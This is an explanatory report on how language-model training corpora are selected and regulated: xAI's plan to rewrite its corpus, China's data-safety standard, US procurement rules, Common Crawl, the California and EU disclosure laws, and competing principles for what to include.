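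The Decoder's *Elon Musk wants to rewrite "the entire corpus of human knowledge"* reports that Musk also asked users of X, his social network, to post "divisive facts" for the training, which he defined as politically incorrect but true. The article links the plan to earlier interventions. In February 2025, for example, an xAI employee told Grok to ignore sources that accused Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI said the change was unauthorised and reversed it. The employee had edited the system prompt, the standing instructions that a finished model receives, and such an edit is much easier to reverse than a change to the training corpus.

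Developers already use models to rewrite text for training, as the Olmo 3 team did for midtraining. Musk's plan differed in its scale and in its aim of correcting what the texts claimed. A filter removes some pages but leaves the rest as their authors wrote them. Under Musk's plan, the model would instead learn xAI's version, much as readers of the Siku Quanshu got altered texts of several hundred works. The plan is also circular, because a model trained on the supposedly faulty texts would decide which of their statements were errors.

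xAI did go on to rewrite an encyclopedia. In September 2025, according to Fortune (2025), Musk said that Grok could take a source such as a Wikipedia page, work out what was true, partly true, false or missing, and rewrite it. He was speaking at a conference with David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, and Wikipedia traces the idea of publishing the results to their conversation there.

The site, Grokipedia, opened on October 27. PolitiFact reports that Musk said his team had told Grok to go through the top million Wikipedia articles and "add, modify and delete". By mid-January 2026 the site had more than six million articles, according to EDMO, a European network that studies disinformation.

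Much of Grokipedia's first version was barely rewritten from Wikipedia. *What did Elon change?* (2025) compared Grokipedia articles with their Wikipedia counterparts and found that 56% carried Wikipedia's licence. Those articles were on average 90% similar to the originals, while the rest differed considerably more. PolitiFact found that where the two encyclopedias differed, Grokipedia's information and sourcing were often worse.

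It is not publicly known whether xAI has trained any version of Grok on a corrected corpus. The company, now part of SpaceX, released Grok 4.5 in July 2026. *SpaceXAI launches Grok 4.5, its first built with Cursor's help* (Moon, 2026) describes it as the first model the company trained with Cursor, which makes coding software. *Grok 5，究竟能有多强？* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Musk told investors in August that the company planned to add all the data SpaceX had produced in 25 years to Grok 5's training data, to make the model an excellent engineer. Grok 5 had not come out by early December.

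Musk posted only a few sentences about his criteria for the rewriting, and nobody outside the company had a formal way to object.

### China: limits on what the corpus may contain

China regulates training data directly. Its Interim Measures of 2023 are binding regulations on generative AI services. Conventus Law's *The Basic Requirements for the Security of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* matches the data requirements in an early draft standard to specific articles of those measures. The final national standard, the Standardization Administration of China's *Cybersecurity Technology* (GB/T 45654, 2025), took effect on November 1, 2025. It is a recommended standard, but officials can use it when they register and evaluate services.

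The standard lists 29 kinds of "illegal and unhealthy" information that developers should look for in training data. The list includes inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, harming the national image, sex discrimination, copyright infringement and breaches of privacy. These are the main tests:

| What the tester checks | Sample | Requirement |
|---|---|---|
| Each source, before and after collection | Random; no fixed size | At most 5% illegal or unhealthy content |
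| Filtered data, judged by people | At least 4,000 items of each type, such as text or images | At least 96% acceptable |
| Filtered data, judged by software | At least 10% of each type | At least 98% acceptable |
| Data the company collected itself | At least 1,000 items | A collection record for every item |
| The same collected data | A further 100 items | None whose owner had forbidden collection |

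A source can be a website, a data supplier or an open dataset, so one bad section could disqualify a whole domain. Companies that use foreign data must combine it "reasonably" with domestic data, but the standard gives no ratio.

The 4,000-item check works well as a statistical test. If 5% of a corpus were unacceptable, testers would expect to find about 200 bad items, and the corpus would have roughly a 1 in 500 chance of passing with 160 or fewer. If 3% were unacceptable, they would expect to find about 120, and the corpus would almost always pass. It would also pass the software check if the software missed more than a third of the bad items. In a corpus the size of Olmo 3's 9.7 billion deduplicated web documents, 3% is about 290 million.

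The software check is weaker than it looks because a company that tests its data with the same keyword list it used for filtering is almost certain to pass. That list must have at least 10,000 keywords (C4's blocklist has around 400 English ones), and the company should update it every week. Neither check counts acceptable text that the filter has removed, so it is safer for a company to delete too much than too little. The drafters did guard against excessive caution in a model's answers, with at least 500 questions that it should not refuse, including some on China's political system and history.

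The list of risks is public, but each company builds its own keyword list and classifiers, so the criteria they apply in practice remain largely implicit. Companies including Baidu, DeepSeek and the cloud businesses of Alibaba and Huawei also helped draft the standard, as did a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

A companion standard covers pretraining and fine-tuning data in more detail. It requires source information, such as a web address or dataset name, for every data sample, according to Digital Policy Alert's *TC260 adopted Data Security Specifications for Generative Artificial Intelligence Pre-training Standards*. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) translated the draft. CSET's *Cybersecurity Technology* (2024) notes that the draft's definition of safety includes censoring criticism of Communist Party rule, and that CSET had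 not found a public copy of the final text.

Nobody outside China knows how closely companies follow these rules. In December 2025, CSET questioned how closely companies would follow them while rushing to develop new models.

### The United States: neutral outputs for federal buyers

In July 2025 President Trump signed an executive order titled *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*. It requires the language models that US federal agencies buy to be truthful when users ask for facts and to be ideologically neutral. Neutrality means that developers may not "intentionally encode partisan or ideological judgments" into the outputs unless the user asks for these judgments or can readily see them.

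That December, Russell Vought, the White House budget director, told agencies how to apply the order. *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) requires them to put the principles into new contracts and to make compliance a condition of payment and continued business. If a vendor refuses to correct a violation, the agency can terminate the contract. Military and intelligence systems that count as national security systems are exempt, although Vought encourages agencies to apply the rules to them where they can.

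The guidance covers training data only through requests for information. Agencies must ask the vendor for a summary document about the model, the system or the data, and any one of the three is enough. An agency that wants more can ask what the developer did in pretraining and fine-tuning that affected factual accuracy, or what it changed to comply with another government's rules. A Chinese company that had filtered its corpus to meet the national standard would presumably have to disclose that if asked. But Vought tells agencies to avoid demanding sensitive technical data where practicable, and he sets no limit on what a corpus may contain.

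A developer could comply with the ban on intentional bias and still sell a model with a consistent political leaning. All the pretraining corpora that Ceron and colleagues examined leaned left, as did Olmo 3's fine-tuning data, but there is no sign that anyone chose the texts for that purpose. An agency would have to find the leaning in the model's outputs, through user complaints or the vendor's own bias tests. A corpus deliberately rewritten to favour one side would more clearly violate the ban, if anyone could prove the intention.

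Agencies had until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and in May the Department of Energy issued instructions for its own contracts. The guidance expires in December 2027 unless the budget director extends it. It doesn't bind companies that sell only to the public, though a developer with federal customers may prefer to train one model for all its customers.

### Common Crawl and the decision not to curate

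Common Crawl has influenced more models than any single developer has. At least 64% of 47 language models published between 2019 and 2023 were trained on filtered versions of its archive, according to a Mozilla study quoted by Common Crawl. Common Crawl has about 18 staff. Gil Elbaz, who founded it in 2007 after leaving Google, still chairs the board, and his family's foundation provides most of the money. Baack reports that Elbaz worried that Google's hoard of data would make it a "monopoly of innovation".

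Common Crawl decides which pages to fetch and publishes its ranking method. But it deliberately makes few judgements about content, apart from keeping out spam. Its director told Baack in 2023 that users should do their own filtering, because a researcher studying hate speech needs the hate speech. He also objected to Common Crawl removing pages to change how a language model behaves, and thought users of the data should do that themselves.

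This is a reasonable policy for a research archive, but it leaves the decision to developers, some of whom have also avoided making it. BigScience, a research project that built an open multilingual model in 2021 and 2022, was trying to choose its sources more carefully. It still included text from Common Crawl, which had become a default source, partly because leaving it out would have made its model harder to compare with earlier ones.

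Outsiders have little formal say. Baack recommended a procedure for requesting changes to the crawl. Since December 2024, speakers of languages other than English have been able to suggest web addresses through a public project. Marketers also try to influence the archive. They study its ranking of domains because higher-ranked domains are crawled more often, which they hope will get their clients' pages into training data.

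### Publishers who refuse or sell

A publisher can block Common Crawl's crawler through its website's robots.txt file. The New York Times has done so, and Facebook was blocking the crawler long before publishers began to worry about AI. A publisher can also sell a licence to its text, but the buyer then decides how much weight to give the text.

Blocking works only for future crawls. In *The Company Quietly Funneling Paywalled Articles to AI Developers*, a November investigation for The Atlantic, Reisner (2025) accused Common Crawl of supplying AI companies with paywalled articles. The archive holds millions of them, according to a summary of the investigation on PPC Land, a marketing news site. According to Reisner, Common Crawl's executive director, Rich Skrenta, said that publishers who objected should have kept their work offline. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025) called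 several of the article's claims false and misleading, including the charge that his organisation had lied to publishers.

The two sides also disagree about removal. In July 2023, the New York Times asked Common Crawl to delete its articles, but Reisner still found many of them in the archive more than two years later. Common Crawl says it has made every requested change "to the extent technically possible", and a Times spokesman said he understood that Common Crawl had deleted most of the paper's content. Removal is difficult because the archive's file format lets staff add to files but not edit them. Even a complete deletion would not affect corpora that developers had already built from older copies, such as C4, which comes from a single 2019 snapshot.

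Developers of large English-language models probably lose little when publishers refuse to let their texts be used. Common Crawl cites a 2025 study that found that obeying robots.txt makes almost no difference to a model's general knowledge. Publishers in smaller languages may have a stronger position, since training on newspapers clearly improved the National Library's Norwegian model.

### Reused corpora and filters

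Developers who release a corpus or a filter also make choices for people who reuse it. Baack points out that the most popular filtered versions of Common Crawl came from teams such as EleutherAI, whose goal was to train a model. They had little reason to keep improving the filters after publication, so later criticism did not change the versions others were already using. He suggests giving support to organisations whose main job would be to filter Common Crawl and keep the filters up to date.

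C4's word list shows how long an old choice can last. It was still part of a standard set of filters in 2026, although the Shutterstock staff who wrote it never decided what a language model should be trained on.

The makers of such tools usually publish them in full, and any developer can refuse to use them. Meituan loosened the common rules, and Reflection AI built its own classifier. But both companies needed time and computing power to test alternatives, and smaller teams may lack these resources.

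## What must developers disclose, and does it let anyone hold them to account?

The makers of open corpora such as Dolma publish their filters by choice. Most commercial developers publish far less, and the European Union and California now require them to disclose some information about their training data. Years earlier, researchers had designed dataset documentation forms that cover more than either law does.

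### Datasheets and data statements

In 2018 Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed that every dataset should come with a datasheet, like those that electronics manufacturers supply with their components. The Virginia General Assembly's *AI Training DataBrief* lists the stages a datasheet should cover: motivation, composition, collection, cleaning and labelling, uses, distribution and maintenance. The motivation questions in *The Why and How of Dataset Creation* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2024) cover why the creators made the dataset, which team did the work and who paid for it. Later questions cover what the dataset leaves out and how the creators drew it from any larger collection.

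Data statements, which Emily Bender and Batya Friedman proposed in the same year, are only for language data. They have fields for the variety of language and the demographics of the speakers and annotators, because a system may work badly for people unlike those it learned from. In another field, the "curation rationale", the creators explain which texts they chose and why, which makes their implicit inclusion criteria explicit if they answer honestly.

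Both forms are voluntary, and nobody checks the answers. They also work best when one team has made all the choices, but the builder of a web corpus often inherits Common Crawl's ranking of sites, a word list from Shutterstock and a classifier from another laboratory, and may not know the reasons behind any of them.

### What an open corpus records

The paper on the Common Pile, a corpus of openly licensed text, comes close to giving a full curation rationale. Kandpal and colleagues take their definition of an open licence from a published standard and explain how they applied it to each kind of source. To find openly licensed web pages, for example, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for licence notices. Some notices covered only a photograph on the page, so they also checked the largest domains by hand. For YouTube, they picked more than 2,000 channels that release their own speech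 under an open licence, and transcribed 1.1 million videos.

They also acknowledge that some falsely licensed works may have slipped through, that owners may have changed their licences since late 2024, and that a government document in the public domain may quote a book still in copyright.

Because the Common Pile team wrote its rule down, others can disagree with it on specific points. KL3M, a similar corpus, excludes text under a common Creative Commons licence that the Common Pile accepts, so it contains almost nothing but government documents. Another, the Open License Corpus, includes conversations from the technology forum Hacker News, although the forum has no open licence.

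Commercial developers used to disclose more than they do now. OpenAI's 2020 paper on GPT-3 gives the formula for its quality filter. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the text only as "curated and filtered for quality and safety". The survey of 55 technical reports found that some developers don't mention any method of removing harmful text. *How Big AI Developers are Skirting a Mandate for Training Data Transparency*, a March 2026 article in Tech Policy Press, attributes the growing secrecy to competition and the wish to avoid liability.

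Researchers at Stanford score developers on their openness in the Foundation Model Transparency Index. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (Shen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the first edition, in 2023, had ten indicators for data, including its size and composition, how the developer processed and curated it, and whether it contains copyrighted or personal material. *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide* (Orr, 2026) reports that in the December 2025 edition, training data was among the most opaque aspects of AI systems. Developers disclosed particularly little about the data's characteristics and how they had acquired it.

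### California's twelve items

California's Assembly Bill 2013 (AB 2013) took effect on January 1, 2026. It requires developers to post a "high-level summary" of the datasets used to develop any generative AI system they have released to Californians since the start of 2022. It exempts systems used only for security, operating aircraft or federal defence.

The current text, reproduced in AGORA's *California AB-1170, SEC. 35 (Generative AI Training Data Documentation 2025)*, lists twelve items. The table compares them with OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, which covers all the company's systems in fewer than 300 words.

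| Required item | OpenAI's answer |
|---|---|
| Sources or owners of the datasets | Public data, partners, users, human trainers, researchers |
| How the datasets serve the system's purpose | They help it "better understand human language and the world" |
| Number of data points | Trillions of tokens |
| Types of data | Text, images, audio, audiovisual content |
| Copyright, trademark or patent protection | Some data may be under copyright; some is in the public domain |
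| Whether the developer bought or licensed the data | It works with partners to access some data |
| Personal information | Some data may include it |
| Aggregate consumer information | Some data may include it |
| Any cleaning or processing, and its purpose | "A variety of techniques", to improve performance and accuracy |
| When the developer collected the data | From about 2018, and still collecting |
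| When it first used the data | 2021 |
| Use of synthetic data | Yes |

OpenAI trained GPT-3 in 2020, so the date of 2021 presumably refers only to systems that the law covers.

The law does not define "high-level". ECJ, a law firm, notes that an earlier draft would have required a description of each dataset, and says that a single summary of all of them arguably conflicts with the law's text and purpose. Shen and colleagues attribute the weaker wording to objections about trade secrets and technical feasibility. The bill's supporters wanted Californians to be able to make informed choices between AI products, which is hard with answers as general as OpenAI's.

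Other companies have been about as vague. According to Goodwin's *California’s AB 2013 Takes Effect* (2026), Anthropic addresses each of the twelve items and says it runs its own web crawler, but neither Anthropic nor OpenAI names a specific dataset. Google posted one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to Gemini. Inflection AI, in its *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025), describes the purpose of its datasets as furthering its mission to unite "emotional intelligence (EQ) and raw intelligence (IQ)". In *Why is Anthropic’s training data disclosure AI-generated?*, Johnston argues that Anthropic appears to have had a chatbot write its disclosure.

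Companies risk little if their disclosures are inadequate. LawAI, a legal research institute, points out that California's AB 2013 has no enforcement provision of its own. The state's Attorney General would probably have to use the Unfair Competition Law, which Shen and colleagues say carries a maximum penalty of $2,500 per violation.

### xAI's lawsuit

xAI sued California over the law on December 29, 2025. It argued that AB 2013 takes its trade secrets without compensation, compels it to speak and denies it due process, all contrary to the US Constitution. Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* quotes the company's description of the law as a regime that "hands competitors a roadmap".

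In March 2026 Judge Jesus Bernal refused xAI's request to suspend the law while the case continues. He wrote that xAI had a "distinct possibility" of winning, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block California training data disclosure law* (2026). But xAI had to show that it was likely to win, and Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports that he found too many "generalizations and hypotheticals" in its argument. xAI has appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states.

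Trade secrets can count as property under the Constitution. LawAI explains that a specific recipe is easier to claim as a trade secret than general information, which gives competitors less to copy. If a few sentences like OpenAI's satisfy AB 2013, xAI will find it hard to show that compliance would reveal a trade secret, and the state will struggle to show that such a summary is much use to the public. xAI itself has argued that the law does not explain how consumers would benefit.

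### The European template

The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which include nearly all large language models, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form it must take. The summary must cover every stage of training, and providers of free, open models must publish one too.

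The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, but providers of models already on the market by that date have until August 2027 to comply. The Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the duty in August 2026. It can fine a provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, so the 3% limit applies to any company with a turnover above €500 million.

| Field | What the provider must give | OpenAI's entry for GPT-6 Astra |
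|---|---|---|
| Amount of text | One of three size ranges | More than 10 trillion tokens |
| Languages | A description, with a focus on official EU languages | "Strong English coverage", substantial representation of EU languages |
| Large public datasets | Name, link, and approach to selecting any part used | Common Crawl |
| Licensed datasets | Whether it has licences, and for which media | "Other", with a note on partnerships |
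| Other private datasets | Names if publicly known, otherwise a description | A "diverse set of domains and contexts" |
| Crawled websites | Crawler, dates, and the top 10% of domain names by amount of content | GPTBot; March 2013 to May 2026; kinds of site, without names |
| User data | Which services it came from | Products such as ChatGPT and Codex |
| Synthetic data | The models that produced it | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed specialised models |
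| Other sources | A description | Data made by OpenAI and its vendors, some with experienced professionals |
| Copyright opt-outs | How it respects them | Its crawler obeys robots.txt |
| Illegal content | A general description of how it removes it | Methods that "may include" keyword rules and classifiers |

Some fields would reveal little even if providers completed them carefully. The middle size range runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so it would include both BERT and Olmo 3, even though Olmo 3 was trained on about 2,000 times as much text. The Commission asks for almost no information about licensed data, reasoning that the owners already know what they agreed to.

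OpenAI also departs from the template in places. Its filing includes an "Other" box for licences, while the template has only "Yes" and "No". The crawling dates begin more than two years before OpenAI was founded in December 2015, and they don't match the 2018 start date in its Californian summary. Perhaps some of the text came from older crawls by others, but OpenAI doesn't explain this in the filing.

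### Selection is mostly left out

The template contains very little about how providers choose texts. The field for illegal content excludes "data selection practices, for example to increase the capability of the model", so a provider doesn't have to mention its quality classifier there. It also doesn't have to disclose how much of each source it used. The Commission left such details out to protect "the precise manner in which providers curate the data" as a business secret.

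In one field, a provider that used only part of a large public dataset must indicate its general approach to choosing that part. OpenAI says it filters public data for quality, so it presumably used only part of Common Crawl. But in its entry, OpenAI doesn't describe how it chose that part or list the versions of the archive it used.

If providers listed their top domains as required, the owner of a large site could learn that a company had trained on it. The Commission recommends that providers voluntarily answer questions from the owners of unlisted sites. In December 2025, an OpenAI representative urged California legislators not to make developers tell copyright holders whether their works are in the training data, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Urges California Lawmakers To Drop Copyright Transparency* (2025).

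None of this would help someone whose pages a filter dropped. A site could be missing from the list because it is small, because the crawler never visited it or because a classifier rejected it, and the owner could not tell which.

### What companies have filed

The AI Accountability Lab (AIAL), a research group in Dublin, looks for these summaries and grades them. *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), which AIAL published five days after enforcement began, reports that no provider had named the specific websites it crawled. Many named Common Crawl without saying which version, so nobody could look up the pages. The summaries were also hard to find, and some turned up only by accident.

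Enforcement seems to have prompted some companies to file. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated July 30, three days before fines became possible. AIAL's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, had 80 summaries by early December, about twice as many as in August. In August, MiniMax was the only Chinese company with a summary, but the December list also includes DeepSeek, Tencent and ByteDance. AIAL thinks another 46 models need a summary and don't have one.

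The group grades each summary for transparency and for usefulness. Only 11 of the 64 graded by December scored above C+ for usefulness. They came from Adobe and from smaller or openly funded developers, such as Pleias in France and the Swiss AI Initiative. The summaries from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all got a D+, and xAI's for Grok 4.5 got a C, despite the company's lawsuit in California.

These judgements come from researchers who want fuller disclosure, and a regulator may read the Act more leniently. According to AIAL, the AI Office is investigating whether the summaries comply. The Office can check that a provider has filled in the form correctly, but it will not check whether particular works were in the data.

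### Knowing what without knowing why

Will Orr, who studies how people make datasets, thinks more detail of this kind would not produce accountability. In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, he distinguishes knowing what a dataset contains from knowing why the developer chose it. Those reasons determine whose writing is included and whose interests the developer protects, and an outsider who doesn't know them has nothing to contest.

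Orr adds that documentation can be misleading even when it is accurate. People build datasets by trial and error but document the process afterwards as an orderly series of steps, so readers can't see where someone might have decided differently. In an earlier interview study with Kate Crawford, Orr (2024) found that datasets reflect their creators' personal judgements and trade-offs, made under social, technical and organisational constraints.

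Orr's criticism fits the European template well, since the Commission chose to leave out selection practices. It fits California's law less well, because two of the law's twelve items require developers to state a purpose. OpenAI answered that it processes data to improve performance and accuracy, a reason that would justify almost any filter. A useful answer would have to name a particular rule and the tests on which it improved the model's results.

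Orr may also underrate what people can learn from the text alone. Dodge and colleagues found how much African American English the C4 word list removed. To do this they needed the list and a version of the corpus made without it, but not a statement of Google's reasons. Gururangan and colleagues could copy GPT-3's classifier because OpenAI had described how it worked. Access to the data and the rule is probably more useful than the developer's explanation for finding out whom a filter affects, though an explanation matters more when someone wants the rule changed.

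Shen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by working out the least access that each aim of disclosure requires. A written description is enough to tell people whether a developer used any personal information. To find out whether it used a particular document, they need to query the dataset. To judge whether the data represent society, they need a large random sample or the whole dataset. The Californian and European laws require developers of ordinary chatbots to provide only descriptions.

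Developers' descriptions of their training data also need checking. Shen and colleagues compare them with American food labels, which inspired some early proposals for documenting AI data. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration tested random samples and found that 48% of products misstated their vitamin A and C content. It later stopped this testing, and from 1998 to 2008 it obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels. Checking a training summary would be harder, because an inspector with access only to the finished model can rarely establish what was in its training data.

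Courts can grant much more access to training data than anything in AB 2013 does. In a copyright case against OpenAI, a judge allowed the plaintiffs to inspect training data. But this access is available only to people who can afford to sue, and only if they object to their work being included, because leaving a work out gives no one a copyright claim.

### Secrecy, lawsuits and cost

Developers can reasonably withhold some details. Finding a good mixture of sources is expensive, since it can take many trial models, as it did for Olmo 3, and a competitor could copy a published mixture for free. Publishing a filter also helps anyone who wants to get past it. When Graf and colleagues studied how propaganda might enter pretraining data, they could simulate Olmo 3's filters because the Allen Institute for AI had released them.

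A developer can explain its reasons for a selection rule while keeping its exact data mixture secret. Reflection AI competes commercially, yet it published how it chose Beam's filters and how much they removed. Another developer could say that it drops pages with sexual content, and roughly how many, without releasing the classifier or its threshold.

The risk of lawsuits probably deters disclosure more than competition does. Kandpal and colleagues note that copyright cases against AI developers could lead to billions of dollars in damages. Shen and colleagues think a company may rationally prefer to break the disclosure law, and risk a $2,500 penalty, than to supply evidence to people who might sue it. The makers of the Common Pile could be open partly because they had used licensed text. The two 7-billion-parameter models they trained on it performed about as well as Meta's first two Llama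 models of that size. Those Llama models were already old by then, but the comparison suggests that openness did not make the corpus useless.

Fear of liability can also lead to over-reporting. After the United States required food companies to declare sesame, more products listed it as an ingredient, because declaring too much was less risky than declaring too little. OpenAI and Google similarly state that their data "may" include copyrighted or personal material, without confirming any specific instance.

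A record of the texts a developer excluded would be less risky for it in a copyright case than a list of those it included, because the record reveals little about which works a model was trained on. It could still embarrass the developer, for instance by showing that a rule removes one group's writing much more often than another's.

The work involved is a serious objection to keeping a record for each page, but not to keeping one for each rule. A pipeline like Olmo 3's might need a few dozen entries, whereas the editors of the Siku Quanshu wrote thousands, one for each work they catalogued but did not copy.

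### A sample entry

The entry below shows how a developer might record a decision to apply C4's word list to a new corpus. The 31% and the dialect figures are Dodge and colleagues' findings about C4. The other details are invented.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Rule | Remove a whole web page if it contains any of about 400 listed words (list attached) |
| Reason | To keep pornography out of the pretraining corpus |
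| Decided by | Head of pretraining data, March 3, 2026; next review in March 2027 |
| Amount removed | 7% of pages that had passed the earlier filters; in a sample of removed pages, 31% were largely sexual |
| Groups affected | The rule removed 42% of pages in African American English, 32% in Hispanic-aligned English and 6.2% in White-aligned English |
| Appeal | Anyone may object to the rule. A reviewer outside the data team replies in writing within 60 days. Any change applies to the next corpus |

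A reader could challenge this rule without seeing any of the corpus. The stated reason covers less than a third of the pages in the sample, and the rule removes African American English nearly seven times as often as White-aligned English. The reader might propose using a classifier trained to recognise pornography instead. If the developer replied that it lets too much through, the two could settle the disagreement by testing both methods on the same pages. A developer who had to complete the fourth and fifth rows might also notice the problem and drop the rule before anyone complained.

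The row on affected groups would be the hardest to fill in because developers would have to estimate who wrote the pages. The entry should therefore also give the method and its error rate. The entry for a quality classifier would need to describe the reference set and name the tests that justified using it. DCLM's developers have already published both.

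## Which principles could govern inclusion, and where do they conflict?

A developer who records a reason for each filtering rule still has to justify that reason. People have defended at least seven principles for choosing training texts: usefulness, accuracy, representation, a range of viewpoints, preventing harm, consent, and including everything. These principles can conflict, since a text may meet one and fail another.

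### Usefulness and accuracy

Most developers choose texts for usefulness, so a page belongs in the corpus if it improves the model's performance on its tasks. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* argues that nobody can rank a proof, a poem and a news article without knowing what they are for, so every selection method has a target even if the developer never states one. The Apple team behind the paper made its target explicit by scoring web pages on their similarity to more than 14,000 benchmark examples. It chose pages that closely match one example over pages that loosely match many, so a page on an obscure subject can get in if it closely matches a single benchmark question.

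This principle counts only the tasks that somebody tests. In the Norwegian experiments, training on fiction lowered the total score, but none of the tests involved telling a story.

Accuracy is a separate standard. US purchasing rules require truthful answers, and a developer might try to achieve that by keeping false statements out of the corpus, since a model can learn a falsehood that appears often enough. Applied strictly, this rule would exclude novels, and someone would have to decide which statements are false. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) defines a correct answer as one that people can conclusively verify, or one that an overwhelming majority from varied backgrounds would accept. That definition was written for a model's answers, and its second half would be risky as a filter for training texts. Most doctors once blamed stomach ulcers on stress,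 so a filter based on agreement might have dropped the first papers on the bacterium that causes many ulcers.

### Representation and plurality

Representation concerns whose writing the corpus includes. In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that every stage, from who gets online to what a filter keeps, favours people whose views already dominate. They want developers to seek out communities that the web underrepresents, and to choose what to include rather than mainly filter out unwanted text.

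Jo and Gebru (2019), in *Lessons from Archives*, describe how archivists decide what to collect. An archive starts with a mission statement naming the subjects or groups it collects. The Hoover Archives in California then sets a more specific collection policy, appraises each source, and checks individual items, which staff may still discard if they are private or irrelevant. Archivists also record these decisions. As an example, Jo and Gebru drafted a mission statement for a corpus to complement WebText, the Reddit-based collection behind GPT-2. It would gather American English from people who rarely write online, for instance by recording oral histories in rural areas and immigrant neighbourhoods.

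Archives and museums choose material according to a published policy. *Social Inclusion in Curated Contexts* (2022) points out that they don't aim for an unbiased sample. Jo and Gebru concede that choosing by policy gives archivists a lot of power, and that the staff and record-keeping would be expensive at the scale of a training corpus.

Plurality concerns opinions, and Sorensen and colleagues distinguish three kinds of pluralistic model. An "Overton" model presents every reasonable answer, a "steerable" one adopts whatever perspective the user asks for, and a "distributional" one gives each answer as often as some chosen population does. If 5% of people hold a reasonable view, an Overton model always mentions it, while a distributional model gives it as its answer 5% of the time. The three probably call for different corpora, so a developer who promises "a range of viewpoints" still has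 to decide what mix of texts to use.

Even a balanced corpus may not produce a model whose answers match the public's, because fine-tuning can change them. Sorensen and colleagues compared models' answers with national surveys and found that nearly all the models they tested were further from the public's answers after fine-tuning. For Google's Gemma 7B, the distance from Japanese respondents' answers rose from 0.33 to 0.51, where 0 is a perfect match. They also warn of false balance, in which a model presents a baseless view as a reasonable one.

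### Harm and consent

Young makes a strong case for removing harmful text in *If It's Nice, Do It Twice*. Users can often get around safety training added after pretraining, but a model that never learned something dangerous can't reveal it. Young also thinks that much harmful text, such as racist rhetoric and gory descriptions, contains almost nothing useful, so a model loses little without it. The experiments on weapons biology support the first point for a narrow subject. The 4chan experiments count against extending that point to abuse, because models trained on some abusive text were easier to steer away from producing it.

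Under a consent principle, inclusion depends on the author's wishes, regardless of the text's content. Ziems and colleagues class people whose web pages are in pretraining corpora as data workers, and note that many don't know they are included. Jo and Gebru suggest following the example of Mukurtu, a platform where Indigenous communities store their own material, flag what is sensitive, and set who may see, use and circulate it.

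Asking every writer for permission would be impractical for billions of pages. Conversations are especially difficult because they have several authors. If twelve people wrote a thread and each independently had a 90% chance of agreeing, all twelve would agree only 28% of the time (0.9¹²). The Common Pile includes only openly licensed or public-domain text, which avoids individual requests but leaves out most of what people write online.

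### Taking everything

Goldberg (2021), in *A criticism of Stochastic Parrots*, argued that a language model should reflect how people use language. A model that had never seen a slur would let abuse through if used for moderation. Novelists and rappers use offensive words too, so he suggested that applications needing clean output could do their own filtering. He also asked who decides which words count as slurs. The no-filter experiments give his position some technical support, at least for developers with enough computing power.

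*Changing the World by Changing the Data* (Rogers, 2021) quotes an anonymous reviewer who claimed that web datasets are now so large that they are "the entire data universe". Rogers replied that most speech never reaches the web and that platforms such as Facebook keep huge amounts of text to themselves. Bender and colleagues describe other losses that occur before any filter runs. Twitter suspended some people who had received death threats while the senders kept their accounts. Older people who blog about age discrimination attract few links, so a crawler is less likely to find their blogs. Some records no longer exist. Jo and Gebru give the example of those that Gestapo officers burned at the end of the Second World War.

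A developer who takes all of Common Crawl accepts these selections, along with Common Crawl's own ranking of sites. Rogers calls the use of whatever is easily available "an act of curation". The developer must also decide whether a page that appears a thousand times should count a thousand times.

This refutes the claim that taking everything is neutral, but not Goldberg's other arguments. A filter can make a skewed sample worse, as C4's word list did for African American English. Goldberg criticised Bender and colleagues' paper, but both sides object to this sort of filter, he because slurs are part of language and they because the list suppresses websites built by and for LGBTQ people.

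Rogers accepts the use of raw text to study a community as it is, if the researcher knows whom the text represents. Someone building a product may want a different selection. Most questions people ask in daily life are about the time or the weather, so a faithful sample of them would be poor training for a system meant to answer harder ones.

### Criteria that have to pass a test

*Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) proposes a stricter version of usefulness. Researchers would first estimate which training texts contributed most to some ability, then look for a property those texts share. If they found that texts explaining each step of a calculation helped with arithmetic, they would turn that into a rule and apply it to new text. The rule would have to beat cheaper methods, such as an ordinary quality classifier, on the same total budget,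 including the cost of discovering the rule.

Matlin and colleagues also want developers to set limits in advance on how much other abilities and safety may suffer, so that a gain in arithmetic could not justify a serious loss elsewhere. Their paper reports no new experiments, and they say their position fails if such rules don't outperform the cheaper methods. A successful test would make a criterion much easier to defend than a classifier's unexplained score, but someone would still have to choose which ability to improve and what limits to set.

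### A model that filters its own corpus

Young wants developers to filter repeatedly. A developer trains a model on the corpus, has it score every document against a written constitution, a statement of what is acceptable, and deletes the documents that score worst. The developer then trains a new model on the rest and repeats the process until a model rates everything in its own training data as acceptable. If the first round removes 80% of the harmful text and the second removes half of what remains, 10% is left. People could then check a sample of the final corpus, which is much easier than inspecting a model's internal workings. Meta reportedly used Llama 2 to filter data for Llama 3, but nobody has tested the full procedure.

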